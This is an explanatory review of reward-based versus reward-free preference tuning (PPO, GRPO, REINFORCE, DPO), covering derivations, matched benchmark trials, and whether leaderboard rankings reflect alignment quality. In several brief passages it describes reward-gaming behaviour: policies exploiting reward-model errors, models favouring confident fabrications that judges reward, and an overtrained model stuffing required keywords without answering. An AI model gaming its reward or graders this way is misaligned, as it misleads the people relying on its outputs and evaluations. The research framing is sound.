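# Reward-based and reward-free preference tuning: do benchmark rankings track alignment quality?

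## What are reward-based and reward-free methods, and what would it mean to rank them?

Preference tuning is the stage of language-model training in which developers adjust a model using judgements that one answer is better than another. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and usually after a shorter stage in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Most people know it as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI said it had used to train ChatGPT when it announced the model in 2022.

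Reward-based methods use the judgements to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Reward-free methods train the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023).

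Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, observed that the most successful products, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, came from reward-based training with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), while the leading results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO, a reward-free method. The companies might have been using the weaker method, or the benchmarks might have been missing part of what makes a model good. Xu and colleagues also investigated whether academic groups had been running PPO badly, and in their own trials carefully tuned PPO outperformed DPO.

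The companies' methods are only partly public. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who has built several open models, quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT used the same methods as InstructGPT, its documented predecessor. But Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex later models have not released their full recipes.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

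In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy. It assigns each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability, π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

The imitation stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make each next token of those answers more likely. SFT teaches the model to respond to a question instead of continuing it, but it uses only examples to copy. Preference data also includes examples to avoid, because each preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked better (chosen, y_c) and one worse (rejected, y_r). According to Lambert, OpenAI trained InstructGPT using roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000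 prompts for the reinforcement learning that followed.

To turn pairs into scores, both families usually borrow a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

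The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of one point gives 0.73, and a gap of two gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero.

A reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs one number in place of the next token. Its training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the judge's actual choice:

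loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong.

The formula assumes that people's preferences do not form cycles and that one scale of quality underlies all their judgements. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, point out that human preferences violate both assumptions, because people produce cycles when different features decide different comparisons, and annotators disagree in ways that pairwise labels cannot distinguish. Standard DPO and PPO both rely on these assumptions, so dropping the reward model does not remove them.

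### Training the policy against the reward model

With a reward model in hand, developers look for the policy that earns a high score without moving too far from where it started. The objective is:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The average is over prompts and the policy's own answers. π_ref is the frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and a high score on very different answers may mean nothing. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

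PPO pursues this objective in a loop. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them, less a penalty that grows as the policy makes each token likelier than the reference model does. A value model predicts at every token how well the answer will turn out. The difference between the outcome and the prediction is the token's advantage, and PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. It also clips each change. With a clipping range of 0.2, once a token with a positive advantage is 1.2 times as likely as when the policy sampled it, making it likelier still no longer improves the objective. PPO therefore uses four models at once (policy, reference, reward, value), and the value model is often as large as the policy. The memory and compute this takes, together with PPO's reputation for instability, did much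 to create the demand for alternatives.

Some related algorithms are simpler than PPO. REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, has no value model or clipping. It subtracts a baseline from the answer's score and raises or lowers the probability of the whole answer in proportion to the difference. A common variant uses the average score of the policy's other answers to the same prompt as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the value model with a group of answers to one prompt, 64 of them in that paper. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four scores 1 and the rest score 0, the good answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.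 If all four score the same, the advantages are zero and the prompt only trains the policy to stay near the reference model.

### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into one. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β

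Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the fraction, whose denominator becomes π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). That denominator does not sum to 1 over all answers, so it is not yet a probability. Dividing it by its own sum, a quantity Z(x), makes it one, at the cost of an extra term, −log Z(x), that no choice of policy can affect. What remains is a KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

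π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy shifts the reference model's probabilities towards high-reward answers, and shifts them further when β is small. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and one scores a point higher. The best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1.

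Nobody can compute this policy directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β × log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers, and the subtraction cancels it. Write h(y) for an answer's log-ratio, log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Putting the policy under training in the place of the optimal one, and fitting it to the recorded choices just as one would fit a reward model, yields the DPO loss for a pair:

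loss = −log σ(β × h(y_c) − β × h(y_r))

Everything in it is computed by running two language models on two stored answers. Training uses no separate reward model or value model, and the policy generates no text during it.

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability the reference model gives it, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the implied probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. At the start of training, when the policy and reference were identical, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693. To raise the probability to 0.9, the log-ratios would have to differ by 22, which is about 0.1 per token for answers of 200 tokens.

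Each pair's weight in training is proportional to the probability currently given to the wrong order (0.426 in this example), so training concentrates on pairs the policy ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1, even though in the first case both answers have become less likely than under the reference model.

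"Reward-free" is a loose name, because the quantity β × h(y) behaves as a reward. The DPO paper is even subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The derivation also means that the two families have the same aim. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the pairs cover the relevant answers, and the optimisation is perfect, then PPO and DPO arrive at the same policy. Any lasting gap between them must come from one of those conditions failing.

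Many variants followed, and Raheja and Pochhi sort them by what they change. IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared loss that aims at a fixed margin, which discourages widening the gap indefinitely. KTO needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, so length alone does not change the score. ORPO merges preference tuning with SFT.

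### Three distinctions that "PPO versus DPO" runs together

Researchers usually compare PPO with DPO in a way that changes more than the algorithm. The two setups also differ in whether a reward model is trained and where the training answers come from. PPO is online, meaning that the policy learns from answers it has just produced, while DPO in its original form is offline and learns from a fixed collection of answers. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that online learning often gives better results. In a table comparing PPO with DPO, any advantage from online learning appears as an advantage of PPO.

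These two choices can be made separately. Xu and colleagues tested an iterated form of DPO in which, each round, the latest policy generates new answers, a learned reward model labels which is better, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The loss is reward-free, but the pipeline still includes a reward model.

Early RLHF work paid people to label the preference pairs. According to Lambert, most popular DPO datasets now use a strong language model instead, and some are built without comparing the answers at all. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A policy tuned on such pairs learns whatever distinguishes the large model's answers from the small one's, which may not be what users would have picked.

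Verifiable rewards further complicate the comparison between reward-based and reward-free methods. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer, and the result can replace r(x, y) in the objective, with no learned model of preferences. Xu and colleagues did this for programming problems, giving 10 points to code that passed every test and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the form now common for reasoning models, GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. These are reward-based algorithms, but a win for GRPO with a checker is not evidence that a reward model trained on human preferences beats DPO. DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, scored answers with a learned reward model.

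| Set-up | Learned reward model? | Source of the answers | What decides which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO for InstructGPT | Yes | Current policy | Reward model trained on human choices |
| DPO as Rafailov and colleagues proposed it | No | Starting model, sampled once | People |
| DPO for Olmo 3 | No | Two other models | Size of the model that wrote the answer |
| Iterated DPO for safety, Xu and colleagues | Yes, as labeller | Latest policy, each round | Reward model |
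| GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* | Yes | Current policy | Reward model trained on correctness checks |
| GRPO with a verifiable reward | No | Current policy | A checking program |

### What a ranking would rank

Four benchmarks account for most of the rankings in this literature. In AlpacaEval, a model responds to 805 instructions, and a second language model, the judge, compares each response with a baseline model's. The score is the win rate, the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Arena-Hard works in much the same way, with 500 harder prompts drawn from real users' conversations. In MT-Bench, a judge grades answers to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10. Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, is a public site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote.

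*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) is typical of how papers use benchmarks. It tunes one 8-billion-parameter model with a range of methods and scores the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which it describes as tests of conversational skill. On AlpacaEval 2, the paper's new method wins 25.15% of comparisons and DPO wins 24.60%, a difference of four or five answers across 805 prompts.

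Alignment quality is how helpful, honest and harmless a model is in use, including where no grader would notice a failure. No single test measures it. Researchers have mostly pursued a narrower goal that Lambert calls empirical alignment, which means performance on specific skills rather than agreement with specific values. He also observes that a few thousand SFT examples can raise a model's scores on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena without a matching gain on harder tasks.

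A ranking by benchmark score need not match a ranking by alignment quality, partly because harmlessness depends largely on avoiding rare failures, which barely affect average preference on ordinary prompts. If a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, a run of 805 prompts has about an 8% chance of containing even one such case, and a single case would lose the model only one comparison. A service with a million conversations a day would produce about a hundred such cases daily.

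Benchmarks can also misjudge honesty, because a judge sees an answer but not the facts behind it. A human or language-model judge can therefore rate a confident fabrication above an accurate answer that admits doubt. Preference tuning may make this worse, because the policy has trained on the same kind of judgements. If the training labels and the benchmark share a weakness, a method that exploits it more will rank higher for doing so.

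A single score also hides trade-offs. In one of Xu and colleagues' trials, iterated DPO and PPO were almost level on the share of safe answers, but PPO was far ahead on helpfulness. Which method ranks first depends on the measure, and combining the measures into one score requires deciding how much weight to give safety. People usually make that decision implicitly when they choose a benchmark, without arguing for it.

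Finally, leaderboards rank finished models, which depend on the base model, the preference data, the labeller, the algorithm and how much effort the makers put into tuning. The 2024 comparison set commercial assistants against research models that differed from them in all of these. It could show that the two kinds of evidence conflicted, but not which family of methods was better. Testing that requires a trial that changes only the method and keeps the base model and preferences fixed.

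## Which family does better when the base model and the preferences are the same?

Since 2024, several research groups have compared a reward-based and a reward-free method, using the same starting model and preference data for both. The reward-based method usually did better, by margins ranging from a fraction of a point to more than 30 points, but it did worse on some measures.

### Conversation and general skills

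Xu and colleagues compared DPO, PPO and iterated DPO, in which a reward model labels the policy's new answers, on conversation. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 human choices between pairs of assistant answers. They scored test answers with a separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which was not used in training. They also had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the chosen answers in the dataset and with the SFT model's answers.

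| Method | Wins / ties / losses against SFT | Wins / ties / losses against chosen answers | Held-out reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | – | 0.532 |
| DPO | 53 / 31 / 16 | 55 / 21 / 24 | 0.611 |
| Iterated DPO | 54 / 33 / 13 | 55 / 18 / 27 | 0.678 |
| PPO | 58 / 29 / 13 | 57 / 21 / 22 | 0.718 |

Iterated DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO on the held-out reward. The three methods were closer when judged by GPT-4, with almost equal win rates against the dataset's chosen answers. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO by 42 to 30, with 28 ties, and PPO to iterated DPO by 36 to 28, with 36 ties.

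Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader trial in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from Llama 2, and used five preference datasets: StackExchange posts, Chatbot Arena votes from 2023, HH-RLHF, and two synthetic sets called Nectar and UltraFeedback. For each dataset, they trained one model with DPO. They then trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to train another model with PPO on the same prompts. PPO therefore used no extra labels, though it did use new answers that the model generated during training. They scored the models on eleven benchmarks, grouped into six categories. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, in points out of 100.

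| Preference data | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
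| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Mean | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Its advantage was most consistent in coding. Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to work through reasoning and maths problems step by step, which may account for some of the gain in reasoning.

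PPO's 2.3-point safety gain is misleading because nearly all of it comes from the Chatbot Arena votes, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. The SFT model had scored 91.8 before preference tuning, so training on those votes made both models less safe. On the other four datasets, PPO scored 0.2 points lower than DPO on safety on average. Safety also accounts for PPO's overall win on the Arena data, since DPO did better there in four of the other five categories. Leaving safety out of the averages reduces PPO's overall lead from 0.7 points to about 0.35.

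On truthfulness, however, PPO did worse than DPO when trained on four of the five datasets, as measured by TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Nectar accounts for most of the 2.5-point deficit, but PPO is still 1.1 points behind without it. PPO did lead by 2.2 points with UltraFeedback, which produced the best models overall.

The near-tie in instruction following also combines opposite results. PPO models did better on both versions of AlpacaEval, by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Since the category was nearly tied overall, they must have done worse on its third test, IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions on things like length and format.

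The data mattered much more than the algorithm. DPO's average ranged from 54.7 with Arena votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, a spread nine times the mean gap between the methods. With Arena votes, both methods scored below the initial SFT model's 56.8.

Ivison and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback comparison on the newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and PPO averaged 64.9 to DPO's 64.1. (One sentence in the paper reverses this order, but the scores are clear.) PPO's whole lead came from instruction following, where it was 5.6 points ahead, while DPO led by 1.8 on truthfulness. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised PPO's average to 65.8. When they then added more mathematics and coding prompts to the PPO training, the average dropped to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. The same change had lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.4 points. PPO has more parts to set up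 than DPO, and a poor choice for one of them can lower scores by far more than PPO's advantage over DPO.

### Different benchmarks, different winners

Two trials at NVIDIA used much larger models, with 70 billion parameters. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected about 10,000 prompts with two answers each, and at least three people rated every answer for helpfulness and four other qualities. The team trained a reward model on the ratings. For DPO, they turned the ratings into 7,221 pairs by marking the more helpful answer as chosen and discarding ties. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT version of Llama 3. Iterated DPO continued from the DPO model, using 20,000 more prompts and the reward model as labeller.

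| Method | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| Iterated DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |

PPO led on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, and DPO led on TruthfulQA and Arena-Hard, so which method appears better depends on the benchmark reported. Most of the gaps are small compared with their uncertainty. The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.4 points, and the 95% intervals on Arena-Hard overlap.

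TruthfulQA is the exception, with DPO scoring three percentage points above the SFT model and PPO four points below it. Wang, Dong and colleagues suspect that PPO's training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses. If so, the drop may partly reflect the model's skill with that format rather than its honesty. But Ivison and colleagues also found PPO weaker on truthfulness, using different data and a smaller model.

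A few months later, reward-based methods won more clearly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant. Annotators compared pairs of HelpSteer2 answers and recorded how much better the preferred one was. Filtering left 6,766 training pairs. The team tried ordinary DPO and two variants that use the strength of the preference. When the preference is strong, margin DPO sets a wider target gap between the two answers, while scaled DPO gives the pair more weight. The team also trained with PPO and REINFORCE, both using its best reward model.

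| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Mean answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| Regular DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 1,497 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues correctly write that no version of DPO beat PPO or REINFORCE on any of the three benchmarks, although scaled DPO tied with PPO on MT-Bench. The larger difference is within the reward-based family. On Arena-Hard, REINFORCE beat PPO by 26.4 points with the same reward model and source of prompts, whereas PPO beat the best DPO variant by 5.7. The team would have reported a modest advantage for reward-based training if it had tested only PPO, and a very large one if it had tested only REINFORCE.

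REINFORCE also showed no gain comparable to its Arena-Hard gain on several tests with fixed answers. It scored 0.2 points higher than the starting model on general knowledge, 0.7 lower on school mathematics and 3.0 higher on coding.

The preferences were not quite the same for both families in this trial, because the reward model had first learned to predict the older helpfulness ratings, which DPO never saw. A supplementary experiment came closer to a matched test by using only the older HelpSteer2 data for both. PPO scored 38.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 49.3 on Arena-Hard, against 32.6 and 47.7 for DPO. PPO still led, but by only 1.6 points on Arena-Hard, where both models scored below the one they had started from. PPO with the older data scored below regular DPO with the newer data on both benchmarks.

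The team tried 75 combinations of settings for PPO and six for DPO, because PPO was more sensitive to its settings. It tried only eight for REINFORCE, so a longer search cannot explain that method's result. Not counting the reward model, DPO took 16 node-hours, PPO 50 and REINFORCE 64.

### Code and instructions that a program can check

In Xu and colleagues' paper, the gap between PPO and DPO is widest on programming problems. Test cases supplied both the reward for PPO and the labels for iterated DPO on these problems, so the results concern how well each method learns from nearly perfect feedback.

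On APPS, a collection of programming competition problems, the researchers compared PPO with iterated DPO because the dataset has no ready-made preference pairs. The starting model wrote five programs for each problem, and the researchers used test cases to sort them into correct and incorrect. If none was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. The table shows the percentage of introductory problems that each version of Code Llama, Meta's programming model, solved within five attempts.

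| Model size | SFT | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13 billion | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34 billion | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

PPO beat iterated DPO at every size, but at 7 billion parameters neither improved on SFT, including on the harder problems. PPO's benefit grew with model size. At 34 billion parameters, it raised the share of competition-level problems solved from 3.9% to 9.1%, while the share with iterated DPO was 3.7%.

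CodeContests is harder still. The model writes 1,000 programs for each problem and may submit ten. With the 34-billion-parameter model, SFT solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, iterated DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. PPO also beat AlphaCode, a larger model built for such contests, which solved 16.4%.

Ordinary DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs stored in the dataset, and after one pass through them the model was producing meaningless fragments of code and scored 0. The SFT model it started from had scored 15.2%. DPO can therefore fail badly on such data, which is a real drawback, but the gap between 22.4 and 0 doesn't measure how much better PPO is when both methods work. Anyone who checked the DPO model during training could have kept the SFT version.

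Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied a milder kind of checkable task, in which a user adds constraints to an ordinary request, such as a maximum number of sentences, and a short program checks each one. They trained with DPO and GRPO on the same prompts, starting from two 8-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, the successor to Tülu 2. For DPO, they collected answers from five other language models and paired an answer that met every constraint with one that broke at least one. GRPO rewarded the policy's own answers for meeting the constraints.

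| Starting model | Test | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| SFT only | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored higher in all four comparisons. It led by 9 to 10 points on IFEval, whose types of constraint also appeared in the training prompts. On IFBench, the researchers' own test of 58 types of constraint that were not in training, its lead was 3.4 points from one starting model and 1.3 from the other. IFBench has 300 prompts, so 1.3 points is about four prompts. Most of GRPO's advantage was therefore on the types of constraint used in training.

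Pyatkin and colleagues' final GRPO model, which started from the DPO-tuned version of Tülu 3, reached 92.2 on IFEval, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One overtrained model was asked how a flower shop should set its prices, with several constraints on the answer. It repeated the required keywords over and over and never answered the question. When they added a learned reward model to the checking programs, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6 and IFEval fell to 86.1.

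### DPO trained online

Nearly all of these comparisons set an online reward-based method against offline DPO. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of online training from the effect of the method. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and with several versions of DPO that differed in how often they updated the model that generates the training answers. Offline DPO used only answers from the starting model. Online DPO updated the model after every training step, and semi-online versions updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

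Every version received its feedback from the same source, which was an existing reward model for ordinary user requests and a program that checked the final answer for mathematics. GRPO used the scores directly, while DPO used them to form pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a request, or of a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers trained separate models for the two kinds of task. In the table, the MATH500 column gives results on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the other columns give results on user requests under two LLM judges.

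| Method | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(Two column headings in the paper's main table appear to be swapped. The labels here follow a later table that repeats some of the figures.)

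Online DPO and GRPO both beat offline DPO by a wide margin. Online DPO beat GRPO on three of the four conversational measures, and GRPO won on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. In mathematics, the difference between them was within the margin of error. DPO with a refresh every 100 steps scored 58.9 on MATH500, so it did not need to be fully online.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested two changes to the loss on the mathematics task. They averaged the DPO loss over every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and then added the GRPO loss. Neither change made much difference. On this evidence, a method's loss matters much less than whether it trains on fresh answers.

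This is hard to reconcile with the programming results of Xu and colleagues, whose iterated DPO also learned from the policy's own programs but still did worse than SFT. Differences in procedure might matter. Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the answers at short intervals and skipped problems on which the model's attempts were all correct or all wrong, whereas Xu and colleagues filled such gaps on APPS with solutions written by someone else. The models and tasks also differed, and nobody in the work described here has rerun the programming trial with frequently refreshed DPO. So far, the 3.2% on CodeContests shows that one form of iterated DPO failed, which isn't enough evidence to blame the DPO loss in general.

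In the conversational trial, online DPO used the same reward model as GRPO and can inherit that model's weaknesses. After online DPO on user requests, the trained model's score on MATH500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0.

### The starting model

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) adds another source of variation. It compares DPO with a method it calls direct reward on HH-RLHF, using Qwen and Gemma models. Each method started once from the family's released assistant (the Instruct model) and once from a version of that model given further SFT. The figures are win rates against the original Instruct model, excluding ties.

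| Family | SFT alone | DPO from Instruct | Direct reward from Instruct | DPO from SFT | Direct reward from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 79.0% | 46.9% | 72.4% | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma | 50.1% | 47.1% | 68.4% | 54.2% | 75.9% |

With Gemma, the direct-reward method had the higher win rate from both starting points. With Qwen, DPO had the higher win rate when training started from the SFT version. Most of that success came from SFT, which alone won 79.0% of comparisons. DPO raised that rate by three points, and direct reward lowered it by five. The exact margins mean little because the two methods were never compared directly and ties were common (507 out of 800 for DPO from Gemma Instruct). But DPO's win rate rose from 46.9% to 82.0% within one model family, which shows how much a comparison can depend on the training step before preference tuning.

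Which family does better may also depend on model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that a relative of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but that the ranking of methods reversed between 3 and 7 billion.

The difference could be negligible in a commercial application. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) covers models for online shopping, where GRPO scored 0.0021 higher than a combination of supervised training and DPO. The paper lists as remaining work repeated runs with different random seeds, which would show whether a gap that small is real.

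### Where the gap is large and where it closes

The gap is largest when DPO learns from answers written by other people or models, while the competing method trains on its own attempts at a task that can be checked reliably. Programming is the most extreme example, and familiar constraints on IFEval are a more typical one. Offline DPO can also fall far behind in conversation if the other method trains online against a strong reward model. REINFORCE led scaled DPO by 32 points on Arena-Hard, and online DPO led offline DPO by 30 on AlpacaEval 2 with the GPT-4 Turbo judge. These large conversational gaps all come from benchmarks that use an LLM judge.

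PPO does slightly better than DPO across a broad set of skills when its reward model is trained on the same pairs that DPO uses. Ivison and colleagues' 0.7 points is the best estimate of the gap, because it covers five datasets and eleven benchmarks. In their trial, PPO does better at coding but worse at truthfulness, and it also does worse at truthfulness in the first NVIDIA trial. For a developer with a fixed set of pairs, PPO offers a modest average improvement, but it takes about three times as much computing and its runs are more likely to go wrong.

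The gap closes when both methods receive the same feedback on newly generated answers. This finding comes mainly from one 8-billion-parameter model, and iterated DPO still trailed PPO slightly on HH-RLHF. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics of these methods, describes online training as a possible remedy for DPO's trouble with answers unlike those in its data, but notes that DPO can trail RLHF in win rate. The trials are good evidence for training online with a reliable source of feedback, but much weaker evidence for choosing the PPO or GRPO loss over the DPO loss.

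## Why would the same preferences yield different models?

In theory, PPO and DPO should produce the same model from the same preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result that holds for any number of preference pairs. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions, where the policy's reward function is defined by its log-ratios. Reward-model training and DPO then search the same set of functions for the one that best fits the recorded choices. If PPO optimizes that reward perfectly, and the policy can represent the best solution, PPO reaches the same policy that DPO finds directly.

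Another argument comes from information theory. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it was trained on, and its labels for new answers from the policy add no new human judgements. By this argument, training the policy with a reward model can at best match training it directly on the pairs.

Yet reward-based methods won most of the matched trials, so some of these assumptions must fail in practice.

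### Answers missing from the data

Xu and colleagues traced the problem to answers that the dataset leaves out. They proved that any policy produced by fitting a reward model to a dataset and optimising perfectly against it with PPO also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset, but not every policy that minimises the DPO loss can be obtained this way.

The derivation of DPO replaces the reward function with the log-ratios of the policy that is optimal for it. If the reward function fits the recorded choices as well as possible, so do the log-ratios, and that policy therefore minimises the DPO loss. This is true even if the policy exploits errors in the reward model, so removing the reward model does not rule out such policies.

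Xu and colleagues illustrated the second half with an example that has one prompt and three possible answers. The dataset contains a single pair, in which answer A beat answer B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reference model gives A and B equal probability, so those terms cancel and the DPO loss becomes log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the policy's probabilities for A and B. The loss is zero when b is zero, for any positive a. The policy can therefore give answer C 90% of the time, although nobody has judged C. PPO's best policy never gives C, because it multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), and C's reference probability is zero.

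The example's single pair and its zero are both unrealistic. With one pair, A has won every comparison, so the Bradley–Terry formula implies an infinite gap in score. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object to this in *The Importance of Online Data* because real scores are finite. But the problem remains when the gap is finite. Suppose many judges compare A with B and prefer A 73% of the time. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when A is 2.7 times as likely as B. Probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0 for A, B and C meet that condition, and so do 0.073, 0.027 and 0.9. More comparisons of A with B would make the ratio more precise but provide no information about C.

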